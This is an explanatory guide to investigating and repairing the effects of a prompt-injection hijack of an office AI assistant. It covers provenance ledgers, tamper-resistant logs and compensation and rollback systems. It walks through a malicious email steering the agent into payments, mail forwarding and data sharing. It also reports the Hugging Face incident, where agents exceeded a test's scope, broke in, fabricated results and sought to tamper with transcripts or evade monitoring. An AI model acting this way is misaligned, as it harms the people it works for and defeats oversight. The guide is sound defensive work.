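El Hamraoui and colleagues automate part of the backward search. A separate detector supplies a suspected starting step. A small language model then works backward through the log, judging whether each step fits the owner's task. It stops after a set number of consecutive steps that fit, because a single fitting step is weak evidence that the search has passed the point where the trouble began.

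In the office case, this method could find the first bad action and still miss its cause. Reading the morning's mail was part of the assistant's job, so that step would pass the test. The investigator therefore also has to look at what the agent had read before it went wrong. The search could also stop too early. If a payment on Wednesday was the first thing to raise suspicion, the model would check backward through Tuesday's legitimate work, find enough good steps in a row and stop before it reached Monday. It is safer to trace a suspicious note directly to the session in which the agent wrote it, however much ordinary work lies in between.

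Sometimes the logs don't go back far enough to show when the hijacking began. Meghnagi and colleagues imagine a company discovering that an attacker has been exploiting its AI assistant through prompt injection for three weeks. If that company deletes its logs after 14 days, the first week is missing. It would have to assume the hijacking began right after the last point at which it has independent evidence that the agent's stored state was clean or, if it has no such evidence, on the day the agent first read outside text.

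### The records an investigator needs

Meghnagi and colleagues recommend keeping at least the prompts, the model's outputs, its tool calls, its queries to document stores and the identity behind each interaction. To reconstruct a hijack, the owner also needs the results of the tool calls, the changes to memory and the logs of the outside services.

| Record | What it can prove | What remains open |
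|---|---|---|
| Inputs the agent read | The hostile text reached the model, and when | Whether the model acted on it |
| Model calls, with full input and output | Which text the model had when it requested an action | Which part of that text led to the request |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | What the agent asked for and what answer it got | What happened at the service afterwards |
| Memory writes and reads | When an item entered memory and which sessions loaded it | Whether the item is true |
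| Credentials used | Which grant opened which service | Who was using the credential |
| The services' own logs | What each service accepted, including requests that bypassed the harness | Why the agent made the request |

The harness can keep most of these records. The owner has to get the services' logs from each provider, and should ask early in case a provider deletes old entries.

A log that gives only the name of each tool call can suggest damage that never happened, because it omits the call's settings and result. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had gone beyond the scope of the test; no outsider had hijacked them. Fortune (2026) reports that most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed. It also quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that every destructive call to the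 cloud service carried a setting that made the service simulate the action without performing it.

El Hamraoui and colleagues' method lists only changes that took effect. That makes sense for deciding what to repair, but the owner should keep a separate list of failed attempts. For example, a payment the bank declined on Monday would show that the attacker wanted more than 4,800 euros and may have tried again by another route.

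Combining the logs is much easier if their entries share identifiers. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend distributed tracing, in which every step of a task carries the same identifier, even when several agents and tools are involved. Searching for the identifier of Monday's session would then return the email, the payment and the second agent's task together. The weekly job would start a new session, probably with a new identifier, so the investigator would have to connect it to Monday's session through the scheduler.

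Investigators read these logs rather than run the agent again, because a second run might go differently and, with live tools, could send another payment.

Such detailed logs are sensitive because prompts routinely contain personal and confidential data. Meghnagi and colleagues advise strict access controls, masking where feasible and a time limit on storage. The time limit conflicts with the need to trace old injections. To reduce this conflict, a firm could keep the full text for a few weeks and a shorter record of actions, credentials and memory changes for longer.

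### Tracing actions to the malicious email

The owner can't use the credential log to tell the attacker's actions from their own, because the bank recorded Monday's payment and the payment of Tuesday's genuine invoice as authorized orders under the same grant. Both payments also fall inside the window, so the owner has to find out where the details of each one came from.

Provenance is a record of which inputs each stored item or action came from. The investigator first marks Monday's email as malicious, then marks every model call whose input included the email and everything those calls produced, such as notes, tool requests and messages to other agents. If a later session loaded a marked note, the investigator also marks the model calls that had the note in their input, along with their output. The investigator repeats this until there is nothing new to mark.

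The items form a graph, with an arrow from *x* to *y* whenever *x* was part of the input that led to *y*. If *m* is the malicious email, the set of suspect items is

*S* = {*y* : a chain of arrows leads from *m* to *y*}.

Let *H* be the set of items that the email actually influenced. If the records are complete, *S* contains all of *H*, because the email can influence a later action only through a chain of inputs. *S* is usually larger than *H*, since a model can have a text in its input without acting on it. If the records have gaps, some arrows are missing, and *S* may omit items that belong in *H*.

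Tuesday's invoice shows how large *S* can become. If the assistant loads its memory at the start of each session, the false supplier note was in the model's input when it paid that invoice, even though the invoice came from a different supplier. The note was also in the input for all its other work on Tuesday and Wednesday. The owner therefore also needs to compare each suspect action with a source the agent could not have changed. The payee, account and amount of Tuesday's payment match a signed contract and the firm's earlier bank statements, so the owner can clear it. Any action the owner can't match this way stays on the suspect list.

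Some agent designs allow finer tracing. The Frontier Model Forum describes CaMeL, which turns the owner's request into code in a restricted language and runs it in an interpreter that tracks where each piece of data came from. With such a system, the log could show that the account number in a payment came from an email rather than from the firm's supplier list. An owner can't add this tracking after the event, so with an ordinary agent the investigator knows only what was in the model's input as a whole.

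Treating an uncertain item as affected means holding and checking it, not reversing it. A ledger that marks everything as malicious would give the owner too much to check and could lead them to reverse Tuesday's genuine payment. But if the ledger omits the false supplier note, every later payment meant for that supplier could go to the attacker.

A rough rule is to check an item if the chance that it is malicious exceeds *c*/*L*, where *c* is the cost of the check and *L* is the loss from missing a malicious item. If a check takes ten minutes of a bookkeeper's time and costs 7 euros, the threshold for a payment of 4,800 euros is about 0.15 per cent, so the owner should check every payment in the window. For a calendar entry that would waste 20 euros of somebody's time, the threshold is 35 per cent, and checking a sample is probably enough. Stored notes need more care than a single payment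 because one note can cause many losses, and tracing them will later help the owner repair the agent's memory.

### The office assistant's ledger

Applied to the office case, the method might produce this ledger:

| When | Action | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | Read the email | Original in the mailbox, full text in the model's input | Malicious input |
| After that | Stored the supplier note | The account number appears in the email | Attacker's |
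| | Added the forwarding rule | The mail service's log shows the rule; the owner never asked for it | Attacker's |
| | Shared the folder | The storage service's log shows an outside address from the email | Attacker's |
| | Emailed three clients | Same session; the mail service has the sent copies | Attacker's |
| | Paid 4,800 euros | The account number matches the note; the bank confirms the payment | Attacker's |
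| | Created the weekly job | The job's text repeats wording from the email | Attacker's |
| | Passed a task to the second agent | The harness's log has the message; the other operator has not replied | Attacker's, effects unknown |
| Tuesday, 10:00 | Paid a genuine invoice | The model's input included the note, but the payment matches the contract | Owner's, keep |
| Tuesday, afternoon | Scheduled Friday's transfer | The model's input included the note; the owner can't yet identify the payee | Uncertain, treat as affected |

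The last two rows have the same provenance, since the false note was in the model's input both times, and differ only in the contract. If the owner later finds a genuine invoice for Friday's transfer, the transfer's status can change, and the ledger should record who changed it and on what evidence.

Some of the damage will not appear in the harness's log because it happened without further action by the agent. The owner needs the mail service's list of forwarded messages and the storage service's record of who opened the shared folder. Each forwarded message and each folder access belongs in the ledger under the agent's action that made it possible. If a forwarded message contains a login code or reset link, the account it belongs to also needs investigating.

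The ledger should be stored where a later clean-up can't overwrite it. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, keep their record of attempts and effects outside the state that a rollback restores. Otherwise, rolling the agent back to Monday at 08:00 could also erase the evidence of what it did at 09:00.

### Asking the agent

The agent's own account is weak evidence, because the agent writes it from its context and memory, which still contain the attacker's text. The agent may leave out a payment because the attacker told it to, or give a plausible reason for a payment it can't explain.

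Agents can also give false accounts when no attacker is involved. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes 44 incidents documented by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Some of these agents fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done.

An agent's account of what it did can still provide leads. If it mentions a job in a scheduler that nobody has examined, the owner can check that scheduler. But if the account includes no other payments, the owner should go through the whole bank statement anyway. The owner should put any questions to a copy of the agent that has no tools or credentials, and keep the original suspended.

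An AI model that reads the logs can be misled too. METR investigated the July incident using models similar to those involved. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, calls the AI analysis "very credulous" and says that the agents' own reasoning often swayed it. El Hamraoui and colleagues require a recovery tool to resist being misled, since the tool fails if the text that misled the agent also misleads it. It probably helps to give the reviewing model the tool calls and results without the agent's explanations. A person should check any finding that a payment or a change of access was legitimate.

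### Keeping logs out of the agent's reach

The office assistant can write to the firm's files, so if the harness keeps its log among them, an attacker could tell the assistant to delete Monday's entries. An agent might also tamper with its log without an attacker telling it to. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* reports METR's finding that at least a fifth of the agents in the July incident were interested in tampering with their own transcripts.

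One common safeguard is a hash chain, in which each log entry includes a digital fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone later changes an entry, the fingerprints no longer match. But the chain can't show that an entry was true when it was logged, or that the log includes every action.

Zhang and Liu demonstrate a related weakness. In their test, a client program asks a separate process to carry out actions. That process owns the data, applies a policy that determines which actions are allowed, and writes a hash-chained record. A verifier then compares the recorded policy with a reference copy of the policy intended by the caller who started the run.

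In one version of the test, the verifier got its reference copy through the client. The researchers replaced the client with one that widened the policy, and it caused a real change that the caller had never meant to allow. The reference copy had changed along with the client, so it matched the record and the verifier accepted the run. The record of what the process had done was accurate, but the verifier had compared it with a false account of what the caller had permitted.

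In the next version, the caller saved its own copy of the policy before the client existed. The same attack caused the same change, but the verifier found that the policies differed and rejected the run, though it did not prevent or undo the change. Detection also required the caller and the mechanism that started the process to be trustworthy, which the test assumed. One counterexample is enough to show that agreement between records is not proof, but this controlled demonstration of one attack gives little indication of how often such attacks would succeed in practice.

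Suppose the assistant's log records a payment to an approved supplier, and a settings file lists the attacker's account as approved. If the assistant can write to both, their agreement doesn't show that the payment was legitimate. The owner needs a list of approved accounts from before Monday, kept somewhere the assistant's credentials cannot open, such as the accountant's records.

For the same reason, the harness should immediately send each log entry to a separate account where the harness can add entries but not change or delete them. This is still not enough if the agent can run code on the same machine as the harness, because the agent may be able to alter an entry before it is sent or turn off logging. METR tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their recent actions, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws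 in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. METR also estimated that only about 75 to 94 per cent of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not verified the fix.

The owner can look for gaps by comparing each entry in the harness's log with the services' logs. If the bank lists three payments made with the assistant's credential and the harness lists two, then either the harness missed one or someone else used the credential. If a payment appears only in the harness's log, the order might have failed or the entry might be false. A perfect match is good evidence of which payments were made, because the assistant can't edit the bank's records, but it doesn't show who told the assistant to make them.

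### What a full audit took at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's investigation illustrates the work involved in a large case. The agents were taking an OpenAI test of their ability to find and exploit software flaws, and the company believes they broke in to steal the test's solutions. No outsider had hijacked them, so the investigators had no malicious email to trace, but they still had to collect and match the records and work out which actions had any effect.

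Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (27 July 2026) reconstructs about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face's accompanying replay gives the exact total as 17,613. The investigators sorted these into about 6,280 clusters, according to the summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The first recovered action dates from 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last from 14:14 on 13 July, an average of roughly 160 actions an hour.

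The agents had worked from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, at another company. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from there while stopping the intrusion. To reconstruct what the agents did, it matched these logs to individual commands and then to its own platform's logs. Much of the material was encrypted, but the investigators deciphered most of it.

A person spending one minute on each action would need about 294 hours, or more than seven working weeks, to read them all. Hugging Face used AI models instead. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how analysis agents went through more than 17,000 events to build the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real effects from decoys. The company says this took hours, while such work usually takes days.

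Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. This also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

The audit reduced thousands of actions to a fairly short list of effects on customers. According to the summary in Schneier, the agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected to the test, and the only customer records they read were operational data about search queries. There were more internal effects, including stolen credentials and access to several server clusters.

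Neither company could have reconstructed the whole incident alone. Hugging Face's logs showed an autonomous agent at work but not whose it was. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* notes that OpenAI identified the agent as its own on 21 July, five days after the first disclosure. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible until it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

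The published account also changed over time. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face corrected its wording on how long the incident lasted. The recovered campaign ran for about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for only about two and a half. The Indian Express puts the episode at two months, during which the agents got into other systems unnoticed, but OpenAI limited METR's 91-page investigation to the week of the attack on Hugging Face. On 25 September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* described many previously unknown actions that outside researchers had found using only public information.

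The office assistant's audit is much smaller. If the harness logged 600 tool calls between Monday morning and Wednesday afternoon, one person could read them all in about ten hours, at a minute each. Most would be routine, and the owner could start with the calls that moved money, changed access or wrote to memory. The other companies' records will probably take longest to arrive, especially those from the second agent's operator, so the owner should request them on Wednesday afternoon and read the harness's log in the meantime.

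## Reversing or repairing the agent's actions

By Wednesday evening the owner has a ledger showing which of the office assistant's actions trace back to Monday's email. Clearing the assistant's context, which many products offer as a single button, doesn't undo any of those actions.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) explains this by dividing an agent's situation into two layers. The epistemic state is what the agent has in its context, including the information it has gathered and its beliefs about the task. Whoever runs the harness can always restore this to an earlier point, because it is only data. The world state is everything the agent has changed outside itself, and how much of that they can undo depends on the action.

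A reset is often not enough even without an attacker. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. According to the annotations, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. The paper also describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for an answer until the run ended. Resetting that agent would leave the account with the wrong name.

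### Four classes of action

Zhai and colleagues sort actions by what it takes to undo their effect on the world. The examples here come from the office case.

| Class | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The action leaves the world as it was | Reading the morning's mail |
| Exactly reversible | Another action restores the earlier state in full | Creating the weekly job, if it has not run yet |
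| Compensable | Nothing restores the earlier state exactly, but another action makes the result acceptable | Making a payment that the recipient later refunds, minus a fee |
| Irreversible | No repair exists, or its cost is prohibitive | Letting an outsider read a client's contract |

Under these definitions, a better model can't make recovery easier once the agent has acted. Zhai and colleagues conclude that only changing the tools can do that, for instance by adding a cancel function or moving irreversible steps to the end of a task.

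An action can't be classified by its name alone. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state, whoever is doing the repair must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A weekly job that has never run meets all three conditions, but the payment doesn't because the owner can't take money out of somebody else's account.

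The class can also depend on who attempts the repair. El Hamraoui and colleagues count only what the agent itself can undo. But an owner can call a bank or ask a client to delete a file, so some changes that are irreversible for the agent are compensable for its owner.

### Why withdrawing a link does not undo a disclosure

When the owner stops sharing the folder, the sharing setting returns to what it was on Monday morning, but the outsider keeps any copies and still knows what was in the files.

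Waghmare and Sufi therefore classify an action by its most serious effect. Their scheme lets a firm lower the class of some actions if it has a good reason, such as a reliable backup, but never the class of a disclosure. A backup can restore lost information, but it doesn't take disclosed information away from whoever received it.

The two papers disagree about how to classify a sent email. Zhai and colleagues list it as compensable because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put the delivery of content to outsiders in their most severe class, even if somebody later deletes the message. Both positions make sense because one email can do two kinds of harm. Suppose one of Monday's emails gave a client false bank details for the firm and attached another client's price list. A correction can repair the false belief if it arrives before the client pays, but the client will still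 know the other client's prices. The owner should therefore record the false bank details and the disclosed prices as separate effects in the ledger.

If the storage provider's log shows that nobody opened the folder while outsiders had access, ending the share restores the earlier situation. If the log is missing or covers only some kinds of access, it is safer to assume that someone read the files.

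Actions of this severity seem common among the tools agents use. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol. Of the 203 tools that do more than read, they put 115, or 57 per cent, in the most severe class. These labels are drafts. One of the two authors reviewed a sample of 148 tools with AI assistance, and his ratings matched the registry's for only 75. He rated 67 more severe and six less severe, so the registry may understate how severe the tools' actions are.

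### Sagas and compensating actions

The idea of compensation comes from databases. A database transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. This works well when the changes take milliseconds, but when they take hours or involve several companies, keeping the transaction open until the last step succeeds severely delays other users.

In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative, which they called a saga. A saga breaks the long transaction into short ones, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, that each take effect immediately. Each has a compensating transaction, *C*₁ to *C*ₙ, which offsets it. If the saga fails after step *k*, the system runs the compensations in reverse order, so the full sequence is

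*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₖ, *C*ₖ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but then fails to book a car, so it should cancel the hotel and then the flight. Undoing actions in reverse order is the safe default because a later step may depend on an earlier one. If an agent creates a folder and then moves the only copy of a document into it, someone has to move the document out before deleting the folder.

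A compensated saga leaves effects behind, unlike a failed database transaction. The traveller may owe a cancellation fee, and the hotel may have turned away another guest while it held the room.

### How agent systems carry out compensation

A programmer writing a saga knows the steps beforehand, but an agent usually picks each step after seeing the result of the last one. The designer of an agent system therefore has to decide who works out the compensating actions and when.

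In Chang and Geng's *SagaLLM* (2025), a language model plans the whole workflow in advance and pairs every operation with a compensating one. A person then approves the plan, and the model turns it into code. If a step fails, the code runs the compensations in reverse order. Chang and Geng tested the system on problems from REALM-Bench, a set of scheduling, logistics and other planning tasks that includes mid-task disruptions.

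RAC leaves the agent free to choose its steps, while a separate program logs every tool call and handles recovery. When a call fails, the program retries it if the error looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the same thing. If neither works, the program undoes the completed calls in the log, starting with the most recent. For each one, it finds the tool that reverses it, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", fills in details such as the booking reference, and runs it. The agent's developer or the tool's own description can specify these pairs. If neither specifies a pair, the program has a language model suggest one. The program then adds a summary to the agent's context so that the agent's next step takes the failure and the undo into account.

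Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and with ordinary agents built on the LangGraph framework, using a benchmark of customer-service tasks. An agent could succeed either by finishing the job or by handing it over to a person without leaving side effects. RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded in 97 per cent of the airline tasks, against 82 per cent for the ordinary agent. In the telecom tasks, SagaLLM succeeded every time but finished the job in only 2 per cent of runs, while RAC finished it in 99 per cent.

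Those tasks describe the possible failures in the instructions. For a harder test, the researchers added three tasks with failures that the instructions did not mention and ran each task three times:

| Task | Ordinary agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs on machines that break down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The same, but the breakdowns are permanent | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
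| Book three flights, where the third always fails and the agent must cancel the other two | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

When the researchers removed SagaLLM's limits for the permanent breakdowns, it went through ten rounds of replanning and about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. The comparison may be unfair to SagaLLM, because its published code didn't run and the RAC team had to modify it. RAC's own result on the flight task is also fragile. It succeeded in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of three with GPT-5.4, which has much stronger reasoning. Three runs are too few to tell whether the stronger model was really worse, but the results don't suggest that better models alone will solve the problem.

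*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of agents that repair faults in cloud services. One agent detects a fault, one diagnoses it, one tries a repair of up to 20 commands, and one can undo the repair. Before and after each attempt, the system calculates a severity score, which is a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service commitments and lost capacity. If the score has gone up, the undo agent undoes the recorded commands in reverse order.

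STRATUS rejects commands that can't be undone or replaces them with safer ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. On two benchmarks of cloud faults, its success rate was at least 1.5 times that of other agents. Chen and colleagues also prove that a failed repair never leaves the service in a visibly worse state, assuming that every undo works exactly and that no other agent is changing the service at the same time. They acknowledge that perfect undo is still a challenge in practice.

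*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats local and remote changes differently. It takes snapshots of the agent's files and running programs, which it can restore directly. It can't take a snapshot of another company's service, so it places a proxy between the agent and that service. When the agent sends a database command, the proxy saves the old values of the affected rows in the same transaction. To roll back, the proxy restores those values, starting with the latest command.

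The Planarian prototype supports this for SQL databases, and the proxy rejects any request it can't make compensable. In a Mario game, an agent that could return to earlier snapshots scored 15 times as much as one that couldn't. In system and database administration, the added time was only 1 to 3 per cent. The low overhead is encouraging, but a consistent rollback is guaranteed only if nobody else is changing the data the agent uses.

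### What changes when an attacker caused the damage

All four systems were tested on ordinary failures, such as broken machines, rejected bookings and agents' own mistakes. Evidence on recovery from malicious changes is even scarcer. *Always-On Agents* found that 27 of the 435 works it surveyed address rollback, but none of them reports how often recovery succeeds after corruption, how much state is lost or what resources it requires.

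Results would probably be worse after a hijack. RAC normally starts when a tool call fails, and STRATUS undoes a repair when the severity score rises. Monday's payment succeeded, and a monitoring system built for server faults would not have raised an alert. A developer can write prompts that make RAC also look for errors of meaning, but someone must first anticipate what a hijack would look like.

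RAC would also undo too much, because it reverses everything in the log, including Tuesday's genuine invoice. Perera and colleagues leave partial compensation to future work. If RAC finds no compensating tool for a call, it assumes that the call had no side effects. This avoids raising an error for harmless operations such as printing a line of text, but RAC could skip the three client emails and still report a finished rollback.

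An attacker might be able to interfere with the undo. When RAC can't determine which details a compensating call needs, it prompts a language model with the inputs and outputs of earlier calls. After a hijack, those include the attacker's email, which might contain an instruction to send all refunds to a certain account. RAC's published tests don't include this kind of attack. An owner who uses such a tool should give it only the ledger entries marked for reversal and take account numbers from records the assistant could not change. A person should approve any compensation that moves money. The tool also needs its own credentials with narrow permissions, since the owner has revoked the assistant's.

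El Hamraoui and colleagues, who do count hidden malicious instructions among the reasons an agent goes off course, are more cautious. Their method sorts the agent's changes into reversible and irreversible ones, but it hands the incident to a person as soon as it finds any change. They leave automatic reversal to future work.

Before reversing an action, the owner has to know whether it happened. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark with 36 workflows and 36 fault scenarios, includes cases where a service completes a request but its reply gets lost. The agent then records a timeout for a payment that went through. These are system faults rather than attacks, but the same confusion can arise in a hijack, so the owner should check each payment marked "failed" against the bank statement.

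### Blocking actions that have no undo

Planarian and STRATUS avoid some of these problems by refusing actions they can't reverse. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) bases this refusal on a score for how reversible an action is. Before an agent changes anything, the program searches a handwritten catalogue for a sequence of actions that would undo the change. It gives each step a score from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores close to 1, a step that compensates for the change at a loss, such as a cancellation fee, scores less, and an irreversible effect scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks the agent's action if that score is below 0.80.

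Kang and colleagues tested this with six models on three kinds of customer-service task. The mean task score improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task. On airline tasks, the score of a small model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 0.351 to 0.462, while that of the stronger Qwen3.5-27B fell from 0.660 to 0.541. The score probably fell because the program blocked legitimate work as well as mistakes. Task scores don't measure how much harm the program prevented, and no attacker took part in the tests.

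Waghmare and Sufi used recordings of injected agents. They could identify the responsible action in 29 of the runs where the attack succeeded. Their guard, which requires a person's approval for actions that are hard to reverse, would have paused all 29. A simpler rule that distinguishes only between reading and writing would have paused 18. Pausing the other 11 requires treating a web page fetch as a possible leak, which is reasonable because an agent can put private data in the address it requests.

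The recordings come from a single older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and they can't show whether a person would have refused. The guard would also have asked for approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, or about 1.6 times per run. An office owner might accept that many prompts for payments and folder shares. But people tend to start approving without reading when every routine reply to a client needs approval.

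### When later work depends on a malicious change

The four agent systems mostly roll everything back to an earlier point. The office owner needs a more selective method, because people and agents have kept working since Monday.

Suppose that the assistant also copied the false account number from its note into the firm's supplier list. On Tuesday a bookkeeper added a new contact name and delivery address to the same entry. Restoring the list from Sunday's backup would remove both the false number and the bookkeeper's work. In this case, the owner can easily avoid that by changing back only the account number.

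Waghmare and Sufi tested ways to undo an agent's changes to text files in 48 small trials. Restoring the whole file recovered the original text but erased any later edits by a colleague. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, kept those edits if they were in a separate paragraph. If they overlapped with the agent's change, the procedure left the conflict unresolved.

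A merge can detect that two people changed the same paragraph, but not that one piece of work relied on another. If the bookkeeper copied the false account number into a list of next week's payments, the merge won't flag the error, because the list is a different file with no conflicting edits. Finding the error requires provenance records.

Researchers built such records for ordinary computers long before language-model agents existed. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes RETRO, a system that repairs a desktop or server after an attack. During normal use, RETRO records an action history graph, which shows how actions depend on one another. Once someone has identified the attacker's action, RETRO rolls back its direct effects, then reruns the legitimate actions that those effects influenced, with clean inputs. If a program had calculated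 a total from a file that the attacker altered, RETRO would restore the file and recalculate the total.

*Intrusion recovery for database-backed web applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2011) describes WARP, which applies the same approach to websites that store their data in a database. WARP rolls back the affected parts of the database and replays later legitimate actions. It can also apply a security patch retroactively. The administrator supplies the corrected code, and WARP works out what would have happened if the site had been running it all along. This removes the attack's effects without anyone having to find the attack first. On MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, WARP reduced throughput by 24 to 27 per cent and used 2 to 3.2 gigabytes of storage a day.

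That tradeoff may be acceptable. The MIT thesis *Automated intrusion recovery for web applications* notes that manual repair takes days and may still miss traces of the attack or lose legitimate changes. *Ancora* (2025) still uses the method. It traces an attack on a web application through the operating system's records, restores the affected files from a backup and replays the legitimate changes. But automatic repair has limits even for conventional software. With WARP, an administrator has to resolve conflicts by hand, according to GUI Testing Wiki's notes.

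### Why a language model breaks the replay

Replay relies on a program doing the same thing again when it gets the same input. Conventional programs normally do, so if the repair leaves an action's input unchanged, the recovery system can skip the action and keep the old result. If the input has changed, the system runs the action again, and any change in the output is due to the repair.

A language model breaks this rule because it usually picks its output at random from a range of likely ones, and small differences add up over a long task. If the agent has a 98 per cent chance of repeating its choice at each of 50 steps, the chance of repeating the whole run is 0.98⁵⁰, about 36 per cent. When the new run differs from the old one, the owner can't tell whether the difference came from removing the malicious email or from chance.

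The false supplier note makes this worse because it was in the input of nearly every model call since Monday. After removing it, a system like RETRO would have to rerun almost everything, possibly repeating emails and payments. Wang and colleagues note that the usual protection against duplicates may not help, because the model writes its request afresh and the new request may not match the old one's identifier.

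For most of the assistant's legitimate work, the owner should keep the recorded result, whether or not the model would produce it again. Even a perfect replay of Monday without the malicious email might produce a different reply to a client who has already received the first one.

Rerunning is more useful for work that contains something from the attacker and that nobody outside the firm has received. If the assistant wrote an internal cash forecast using the false supplier details, an agent without credentials can draft a new one from clean records, and a person can check it. The wording doesn't have to match the old forecast. But if a price quoted to a client on Tuesday is wrong, the firm has to contact the client and correct it, since the client has the original and may be relying on it.

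### Repairing the office assistant's actions

| Item | Undo or compensation | Who must cooperate | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarding rule | Delete the rule; replace any passwords and codes in the copied mail | Mail provider | The outsider's copies of about 54 hours of mail |
| Shared folder | End the share; replace any passwords in the files | Storage provider, for the access log | Any copies the outsider made |
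| Client emails | Telephone each client, then send a written correction | The three clients | Anything the clients learned or did in the meantime |
| Payment of 4,800 euros | Ask the bank to recall it | Both banks, and possibly the police | Whatever the banks can't recover |
| Supplier record | Restore the account number from the contract; keep the bookkeeper's edits | Bookkeeper and supplier | Copies of the false number in other files and in the agent's memory |

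It makes more sense for the owner to start with whichever of the agent's actions are getting harder to repair. Most of the actions don't depend on each other, so the owner doesn't need to work through them from last to first, as a saga would.

If the hijacked agent sent a payment, the owner should call the bank as soon as the fraud comes to light, without waiting for a complete ledger, because the recipient can withdraw or move the money at any time. The owner should explain at once that the order came from a hijacked agent, since the bank's records will show a properly authorized payment. A bank generally can't reverse a completed transfer on its own. It asks the recipient's bank to return the money, and that bank may find the account empty or need the account holder's consent. Whether the owner can claim any loss from its bank depends on national law and the contract, and it is hard to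 predict how either would apply to an order sent by the customer's own agent.

If the 4,800 euros were meant to settle a genuine invoice, the supplier is still waiting for the money. The firm may have to pay again before it knows whether it will recover the first payment.

The firm should contact its clients next, in case one is about to act on a false message. A telephone call is better than an email, because the client has already received a convincing false email from the firm's address. The written correction should give the false message's date and subject and state plainly what was untrue. Some mail systems let a sender recall a message, usually under narrow conditions, but a recall doesn't prove that the client never read it.

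The owner switched off the forwarding rule on Wednesday afternoon, but someone still has to check the mail it copied and the files in the shared folder. They need to look for login codes, reset links, passwords, bank details and clients' confidential papers. A login code that expired on Monday is harmless if nobody used it. A password in a spreadsheet stays dangerous until someone changes it.

The supplier's entry must be correct before the next payment run. The owner should take the account number from the signed contract and confirm it by calling the supplier on a number that was on file before Monday. If the accounting software has sent the false number to another service, such as a payment platform, that copy needs correcting too. *Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) describes Aire, a system that passes repairs from one web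 service to the next, even when some are temporarily unavailable. This works only if the services take part. Otherwise, the owner has to contact each company and ask it to confirm the correction.

The task passed to the second agent can't go in the table until that agent's operator reports what the agent did with it.

### Telling the people affected

Where information has leaked, the best remaining repair is to tell the people it concerns so they can protect themselves. A client who knows an outsider has read the firm's correspondence can question an invoice with unfamiliar bank details, and an employee whose password was in the folder can change it wherever else they use it. Similarly, according to GUI Testing Wiki, WARP can't undo the disclosure of private data but can help an administrator find the users affected.

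In the office case, the names come from the list of forwarded messages, the files in the shared folder and the ledger. Some belong to people who have never dealt with the assistant, such as a job applicant who emailed a CV on Tuesday. The supplier should also hear about the fraud, because an attacker who has seen its invoices can imitate them when writing to its other customers.

A useful notice covers what happened and when, which information the outsider received or may have received, and what the reader should do. It should also give the reader a way to check that it is genuine, such as calling the firm's usual number. The firm should write and send the notice without using the assistant. It should not send the notice as a reply in an existing email thread, because the outsider may have a copy of that thread and could send a convincing imitation.

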